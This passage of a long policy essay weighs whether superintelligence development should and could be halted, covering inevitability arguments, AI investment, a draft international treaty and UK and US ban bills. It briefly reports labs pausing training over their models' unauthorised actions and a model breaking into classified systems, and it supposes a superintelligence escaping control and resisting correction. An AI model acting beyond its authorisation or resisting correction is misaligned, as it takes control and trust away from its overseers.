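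Hunt's claim that imperfect safeguards are useless is harder to defend. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that a safeguard is either good enough or not. Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, thought that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt's figures were one in a trillion and two in a trillion. It's hard to see how anyone could know such odds for a machine they consider inscrutable.

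Hunt's figures illustrate a more general objection to the argument for halting. If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, nobody can be confident that it would kill everyone. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they perhaps cannot settle: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes them for supporting an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. They can't defend their forecast with the chess analogy alone, because the forecast depends on the superintelligence's goal and the gap in ability between it and humans, and nobody knows either.

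The best reply is that a halt doesn't require a confident forecast. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere by fusing nitrogen. According to Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), they calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they trusted the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. If they had been unable to do the calculation, they would have had a good reason to postpone the test, even if none of them thought the atmosphere would burn. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. But people who give this reply can't also claim to know that everyone will die. They need to argue that the risk is large enough to justify stopping, and not knowing what a superintelligence would do isn't enough to estimate that risk.

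A second objection is that the benefits may be just as hard to imagine. Conitzer's ants, for example, could never have asked for the antifungal that would have saved them. Fox says an "unimaginably positive future" is possible, with breakthroughs in medicine and physics, and a halt would prevent these along with the dangers. The usual reply is that people could still get the benefits after a delay, whereas extinction is irreversible.

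This reply is strong if future generations count fully and weaker if only people alive today count. Suppose that a year with superintelligence is worth two ordinary years, that building it now carries a 5% risk of immediately killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would reduce the risk to q. For a society that would otherwise last a thousand years, building now is worth 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900 ordinary years. Waiting is worth 10 + (1 − q) × 1,980, which is more than 1,900 if q is below about 4.5%, so reducing the risk by about half a percentage point is enough to justify the delay. But someone with forty years left to live gets 0.95 × 80 = 76 from building now and only 10 + 60 = 70 from waiting, even if the delay removes the risk completely. The reply also supports only a temporary halt, because a permanent one would give up the benefits of superintelligence.

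The most damaging objection seems to be that the argument would prohibit almost any new technology. Nobody could have listed the consequences of the printing press or electricity in advance, and some of them were irreversible. Hunt wanted development to stop before anyone built GPT-5. Developers have since gone well past it without the kind of catastrophe Hunt feared. Someone could have made the same argument before every earlier model, and could make it again before the next one.

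Defenders of a halt can reply that most technologies fail gradually or locally, so people have time to respond. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, for example, but a superintelligence might fail everywhere at once and resist correction. Past models also provide only limited reassurance if the danger begins when a system can escape human control, since every model below that level would look safe in this respect. This is a good reply, but it makes the case for treating superintelligence differently from electricity depend on predictions about what it could do and whether it would resist. That case would be stronger if existing models already tried to avoid correction when tested.

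## The case that development cannot be stopped

Halting the development of superintelligence might be impossible, even if it would be wise. People who think so point to how far AI has spread, how its developers compete, how much money depends on further progress, and how inventions have come about in the past. Refuting one of these arguments would not refute the others. Some proponents also think a halt would do harm even if it worked.

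### AI is everywhere and getting cheaper

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. The number of AI agents could soon reach nearly two billion if they run on cheap models, according to an upper estimate in Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

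Developers in several countries also release open-weight models. China has Kimi K3.1 Pro, the French company Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If a government shut down one of these developers, that would not stop the others or remove the copies people had already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A home computer may therefore be able to do next year what only a few companies' models can do today.

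Prices are falling quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch used five benchmarks, listed in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*: two in mathematics, one in PhD-level science, and two made up of chess and other game puzzles. For each score and date, the researchers looked for the model that could reach the score most cheaply, based on how much text it generated and the price of that text. This minimum cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost, or roughly a thirteenth, after a year.

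For example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on the science test in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents. If prices fell 13-fold a year for three years, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about 46 cents. But the price of reaching any particular score falls more slowly over time, by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that score and by 32% a quarter two years later.

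The 13-fold figure applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model and cares only about test scores. Few buyers do this, and developers may train models specifically to do well on the tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the posted prices of more than 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, a much slower decline. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while they reason.

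The estimate also covers only the cost of running finished models. The cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research cited in the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Falling prices therefore show that existing abilities will be hard to contain, but not that anyone can cheaply build something more capable. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible can reply that algorithmic progress also makes it cheaper to train a model to a fixed level of ability, so inspectors would have more potential violators to watch each year. How much this matters depends largely on who can get the chips needed for training.

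### Someone less careful

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they continue and may take part in enormous harm. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people there feel they must build superintelligence first because they believe no one else will act responsibly. Samuel Marks, who still works on safety at Anthropic, gave much the same explanation but also mentioned commercial incentives, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

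This reasoning can persuade even people who are terrified of what they are building. Suppose a company's leaders believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if they stay at the frontier, and a 15% chance if they leave it to their rivals. They would conclude that they ought to continue, even if they would much prefer everyone to stop. Their rivals may reason the same way, each believing that it is the careful one. They can't all be right, but the mistaken ones can still act on that belief.

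Recent events suggest these pressures are strong. In 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, but no major developer paused. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI then took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

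This is strong evidence that a company can achieve little by stopping alone. It doesn't show that companies would carry on if a rule bound all of them, and some people inside them seem to want such a rule. Benton himself thinks the technical means of managing the pace of progress can be built. He sees the obstacles as political and legal, because an agreement between companies to hold back might currently break antitrust law. Countries face the same difficulty, because no court can enforce a rule on all of them.

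### The money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, mostly on chips and data centres. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). Much of this money is borrowed, with Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issuing $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

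The developers' own spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. At such prices, investors are paying largely for what future models will earn. A government-ordered halt would destroy some of that value, and pension funds and lenders outside the industry would also lose money.

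A company that stopped alone would lose customers, because open-weight models would catch up with it within about a year. A halt that bound everyone might not solve this problem, since open-weight models could still catch up with the best existing models and leave the leading companies little to charge a premium for. Those companies therefore have a financial reason to oppose even a halt that treats them all equally.

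The best example of money defeating restraint is the reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, which O'Sullivan, a critic of the industry, describes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the formal power to remove him but couldn't enforce its decision against the company's main investor and most of its staff. A government has much more power than a company's board, though it would also face much more organised opposition.

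However, investors don't always push for more spending. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results in late October, according to a Financial Times report cited by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after operating costs and capital investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Developers that need more money each year depend on investors continuing to fund them, so a long slump might slow them down even without a law.

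A halt would also leave existing models in use, and these already bring in a lot of money. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in a year, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as hot. Data centres would still have customers, and companies would save what they now spend on training new frontier models. Nobody knows how far share prices would fall, but governments have accepted very large economic losses in emergencies, as when they closed shops and schools in 2020. The money at stake makes a halt politically difficult, especially before a disaster, but not impossible.

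### Inventions that arrive when they can

The most ambitious argument is that nobody really chooses which technologies exist. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers in its way will "only delay the inevitable". They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, somebody will soon take the next step.

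Barnett and colleagues first point to simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that now produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues think the same happened with language models. They estimate that the compute needed to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

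The argument is much older than AI. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, cites the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who collected parallel inventions made between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway may have been inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that had no contact with one another, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which separate societies will eventually find. For example, when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as Spain did.

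Barnett and colleagues try to explain the obvious counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal and gas could generate electricity at a similar cost. Nobody has cloned a person, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years.

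The biophysicist Gregory Stock reaches a similar conclusion from the way people already use AI. In an extract from his 2026 book, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he lists precautions researchers had proposed, such as isolating AI from the outside world, forbidding it to write code, and slowing development. He thinks these "will obviously never happen", because writing code is one of AI's main uses and companies compete on speed. He jokes that a superintelligence wanting servants would have people build power stations, make chips and mine rare earths for it, which they are already doing. His argument is about momentum and would apply even if inventions didn't have a fixed order. It is a little too confident, since OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused some of their training.

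Simultaneous inventions show that persuading one inventor to stop usually achieves little. They don't show what happens when a government tries to stop every inventor, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminium or the telephone. The failed bans on machinery exports and encryption are more relevant, but they concerned things that already existed and that people could copy. That makes them useful for predicting the effect of a ban on open-weight models, but less useful for predicting the effect of a ban on frontier training runs, which create something new and need a huge number of chips.

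Barnett and colleagues also concede more than their title suggests. They accept that people may be able to delay a technology, which is all a temporary halt aims to do. If a ban held for fifty years and then failed, the technology would have been developed as they predicted, but people would still have had fifty years to work on safety. To count against a temporary halt, their argument would have to show that any delay must be short, and most of their evidence isn't about that.

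Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that having the ingredients for a technology is not enough to make it appear. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't build carts, even though they had good roads and carried heavy loads. The knowledge of how to make Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. AI also owes its timing partly to choices that made little commercial sense. Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. Drago's best example of steering technology is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal.

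These examples are stronger evidence against a fixed timetable than against eventual arrival, since wheels are now common in Mexico City. Drago replies that if any technology that arrives counts as inevitable, and any that doesn't must not have offered a decisive advantage, then no evidence could count against the theory. This is a fair objection to the theory in general, but it matters less for AI, because most people on both sides agree in advance that superintelligence would offer an enormous advantage if anyone could control it. There are few cases to support the theory in which governments seriously tried to prevent such a technology.

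### Who benefits from inevitability

Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this shows that the company doesn't really believe the technology is inevitable, because people who believed that wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. But Barnett and colleagues say they want the technology to arrive sooner, which is consistent with believing that it will arrive anyway. The advertisement shows that they have an interest in being believed, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

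In an essay published by Noema in December 2025, O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues more broadly that the inevitability of superintelligence is a story that benefits the people who tell it. He says executives who present AI as a natural force avoid having to defend their decisions, and when they say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". If people believe superintelligence is coming whatever they do, they may as well leave it to the companies that claim to be the most responsible. He thinks governments are meanwhile neglecting harms that AI already causes, such as the automated surveillance of warehouse workers.

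He also thinks that believing the story helps make it true. Investors fund superintelligence because it seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments hesitate to regulate companies they see as national champions. Each decision then becomes evidence that nobody can stop the process. If he's right, the claim that development can't be stopped is partly a prediction about whether people will believe it. Similarly, depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

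This is a serious problem for the arguments from competition and money, which both depend on what people expect others to do. It's less of a problem for the argument from spread, because copies of open-weight models would still be on people's computers even if everyone stopped believing in inevitability. One person's change of mind also wouldn't be enough to stop development, just as a bank run doesn't end because one depositor realises that it is irrational. Enough people would have to change their minds at once, and each would need some reason to think that the others had.

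O'Sullivan is less convincing about motives. He calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "theatre" and says the contest between the companies is really about profit. But Coxon gave up his job and said executives expressed more fear in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were marketing. People can sincerely believe they are in a race they can't leave and also profit from that belief. O'Sullivan also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. That was a good reason for doubt for a long time, but it has become weaker since AI began proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

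### What a halt would cost

Some opponents think a halt would be a mistake even if it were possible. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to produce medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in six million preventable deaths.

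The weight of this argument depends on what superintelligence would add to the AI people already have. During a halt, researchers could still use today's models to look for drugs, and even drugs designed by a superintelligence would need years of trials. A year's delay might therefore lead to far fewer than six million deaths, but nobody can show that the number is close to zero. Barnett and colleagues do little to narrow the range. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees with them that technology largely determines what societies are like, but complains that they support their prediction of a good outcome with "no evidence or argument".

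Opponents also fear what would happen if only some countries stopped. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that a Western ban would move the research to China, to states such as North Korea, and to criminals: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It concludes that the only real protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one, which could detect and neutralise dangerous AI much as antivirus software does with malicious programs. If so, a halt would leave people without that protection.

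The warning about a partial ban is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a ban that China also joined and inspectors could enforce. North Korea and criminal gangs would still have to find enough chips and engineers to overtake the companies that had stopped. Mindplex also assumes that somebody knows how to build the good superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Until somebody knows how, a country that rushed to build a defender might instead build the kind of dangerous superintelligence it wanted to defend against.

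## The case that superintelligence can be prohibited

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who call superintelligence unstoppable usually haven't grasped what it would do to whoever built it. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they point out that American companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be, and that every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. They don't admire most such regulation, which they think has made housing too expensive, wrecked the American nuclear industry and killed people by delaying new drugs. But if governments can hold back technologies that are mostly good, they can presumably hold back one that would kill everyone, and whether they do is a political choice.

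Hairdressing is an easy case, though, because one state's rules work even if the neighbouring state has none. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The case for prohibition therefore depends on whether rival countries have a reason to stop together.

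### A motive that rivals might share

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Nuclear weapons are different because their owners control them, so each government would like to keep its own and have the others give theirs up. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten its builder as much as anyone else. Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, makes a similar argument about armed forces in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, saying that a country racing for a military advantage could lose control of its own military systems.

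The strength of this motive depends on what a government expects its rivals to do. Suppose it counts a superintelligence it controls as a gain of 1, one a rival controls as a loss of 5, and one nobody controls as a loss of 10. Let c be the chance that whoever builds it keeps control. If the rivals have stopped, building is worthwhile only if c − 10(1 − c) is above zero, which requires c to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, so even a fairly optimistic government should hold off.

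But if a rival will build one anyway, staying out is worth −5c − 10(1 − c). Getting there first is worth 6c more, so the reason to race becomes very weak when c is small but disappears only if control is impossible. On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question of whether some nations would reject a ban with "Not if they understand the threat." This is plausible if understanding the threat means agreeing with them that c is close to zero. More hopeful governments would need good evidence that their rivals had stopped.

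The American government doesn't seem to share their view. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was also announcing that official documents would call all AI "super intelligence", so he may not have meant machines far beyond human ability. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti quotes Vice President Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

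The *Statement on Superintelligence* has drawn support from both American parties. Besides Steve Bannon, the former officials who signed it include Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the *Statement* doesn't specify who would judge whether there was enough scientific consensus and public support to lift the prohibition, or how anyone would enforce it.

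### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty intended to fill this gap. Article I would commit each country not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, it would also commit them not to permit work that materially advances toward it. Article III would put an Executive Council in charge. Its first members would be the United States and China, which would have to agree on every new measure. Either could also veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the treaty day to day.

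Article IV limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training may use, and Article V limits the number of chips anyone may keep without monitoring. The chip limit uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; approved methods only |
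| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Keeping chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer | Free |
| Keeping a larger group of chips | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

The training limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a level at which they expect models to be safe with current methods. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

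Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could train a small model, but breaking the main ban would be impractical. Each country would have 120 days to find every group larger than this and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely if they had to move them. Articles VI and VII extend monitoring to chip factories and to how chips are used, and require a shutdown where monitoring isn't possible.

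Better algorithms would soon make these limits useless. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in five years those 16 chips could train a model in about three days that would take 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better ways of training general AI, training methods that work across many small unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Countries would also have to prevent people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research.

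Sudden advances are another reason for the restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, about two years of normal progress. An approach very different from today's neural networks might need so few chips that the limits would never apply to it.

To enforce the research ban, Article IX has governments keep in contact with researchers, interview them and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. Article X protects whistleblowers, with asylum if they need it, and allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test new models to see whether the limits still make sense.

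Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, because members would refuse such sales by default under Article VI. This would give outsiders a reason to join. If there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows members to take "protective actions". Except in emergencies, they would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the danger was over, and they could not annex territory.

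Members agree in advance not to retaliate against a protective action, but a country that never joined has made no such agreement and might treat an air strike as the start of a war. Under Article XV, a member may leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of chips, and it remains a possible target of protective action afterwards.

### A gradual start

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, and describe one hypothetical path with six stages. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical services. They then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance.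 The full treaty follows in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

This is more realistic than an immediate treaty, but delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, because algorithms could improve and chips and secret data centres could accumulate while diplomats are still building trust.

Some of that deterioration may already have happened. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. If inspectors now had to find out how billions of conversations and agents were being used, they would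 need much more intrusive methods than the draft describes.

Scher and colleagues admit other weaknesses. The treaty would require giving up useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses on investors and risk exposing military and commercial secrets. Because the treaty leaves chips in existence, a country that openly broke it might build a superintelligence before others could react. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

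### What people could still use

Under the treaty, people could keep using the models that existed when it took effect, so hospitals could keep their diagnostic systems and companies their chatbots and coding agents. People with gaming computers would probably notice no change. Researchers could develop new AI for particular jobs such as driving cars, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training limit.

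Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want exceptions for medical AI, write that after a ban "ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often". That understates the effect of this treaty, under which developers could give an old model only limited further training and couldn't replace it with one trained on a larger scale. Engineers could still connect it to better tools or find better ways to instruct it, but its underlying abilities would hardly improve. If governments did have to control inference, people might be allowed to use a coding agent for a shop's website but not for AI research.

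### Two bills and a lawsuit

No government has proposed a treaty like this one, but legislators in two countries have proposed national bans. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted the bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step toward an international agreement. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

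More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that it wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills that individual members introduce without government support rarely become law. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill is unlikely to get much further. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more lawmakers, over 125, backed a milder request, ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

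In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says this means dissolving the company and permanently ending its business. The bill's supporters include some employees of the companies it would restrict, among them an OpenAI safety researcher and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

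The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the Democrats won the November elections, Sanders called on the new majority to pass a ban, Common Dreams reported. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because bills that haven't passed expire at the end of each Congress. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

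Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case is in its first weeks. If the nonprofits won, a court order could stop several leading developers without a vote in Congress, but it wouldn't bind developers in China.

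### What exactly would be illegal

These proposals define superintelligence differently. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A court might have decided that existing models already qualified. The later announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

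Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get round the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Because this definition doesn't compare AI with people, it would cover the "strange" intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, which a ban based on Bostrom's definition could miss. It might also cover systems well short of superintelligence. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to do this to British intelligence already meets the definition.

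Since nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence, the proposals also restrict earlier steps. ControlAI's draft treats hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology as "precursor" skills when an AI can do them without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, as would automating AI research, and good intentions would not be a defence.

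These provisions would affect much of AI, although Miotti says the ban isn't about AI in general. A model that is better at finding security flaws for engineers to fix is usually better at exploiting them too. A developer could hardly train a much more capable general model without improving at least one of the four skills. In practice, ControlAI's draft would probably halt frontier development in Britain.

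Scher and colleagues' treaty has the vaguest definition, any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but the treaty depends much less on its definition. Under the treaty, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Speed limits work similarly, because the police don't have to prove that a driver would have crashed. The difficulty of defining superintelligence is therefore not a decisive objection to a ban. It does mean that an enforceable ban will forbid some harmless work, and that people will keep arguing about how much.

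### Power for governments

A ban would give governments considerable power over researchers. They could monitor a scientist's employment, forbid certain lectures and station auditors in laboratories. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could make an immediate 30-day change to what research is restricted, so a legal project might suddenly become illegal. Smaller countries would have little influence, because the Executive Council could amend the treaty without them.

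The United States and China, the two countries with the most power, would also be the hardest to restrain. The Council needs a consensus to order a challenge inspection or to find that a protective action was unjustified. As long as they are its only members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres or a ruling against its own air strike. The draft lets both gather intelligence independently, but neither could force the other to open a building to inspectors.

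Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues admit that people could abuse the treaty's provisions, and suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight.

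This is a good reply to someone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon. It won't persuade the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes as saying that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger is the "technofascists". In her view, the treaty would leave governments free to use existing AI for surveillance and also give them control over chips and researchers. Whether that extra power is worth accepting depends on how likely superintelligence is, which the treaty's safeguards can't settle.

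### How a ban would end

The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, while the *Statement* and the treaty could allow people to build it eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a monitoring regime can last forever. They say people will need an alternative, and suggest that making humans smarter might help them solve the alignment problem.

Scher and colleagues expect that a ban might have to last for decades. They think a five-year pause could substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also want an internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration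 of power.

The conditions are sensible, but researchers may be unable to meet them under a ban. Methods that work on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, and nobody would be allowed to build one to find out. An international project could reduce this problem by increasing capability in small steps and testing each model before going further. But the United States and China would both have to approve the project, and either might refuse if it expected the other to benefit more. A ban that both intended to be temporary could then become permanent by default.

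The treaty could also collapse early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a government suspected a rival of secretly building a superintelligence, its leaders might compare the danger of letting that project finish with the danger of abandoning the treaty and building one themselves. They would have to decide before they knew how to build one safely, and their suspicion might be wrong.

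## The case for slowing development instead of stopping it

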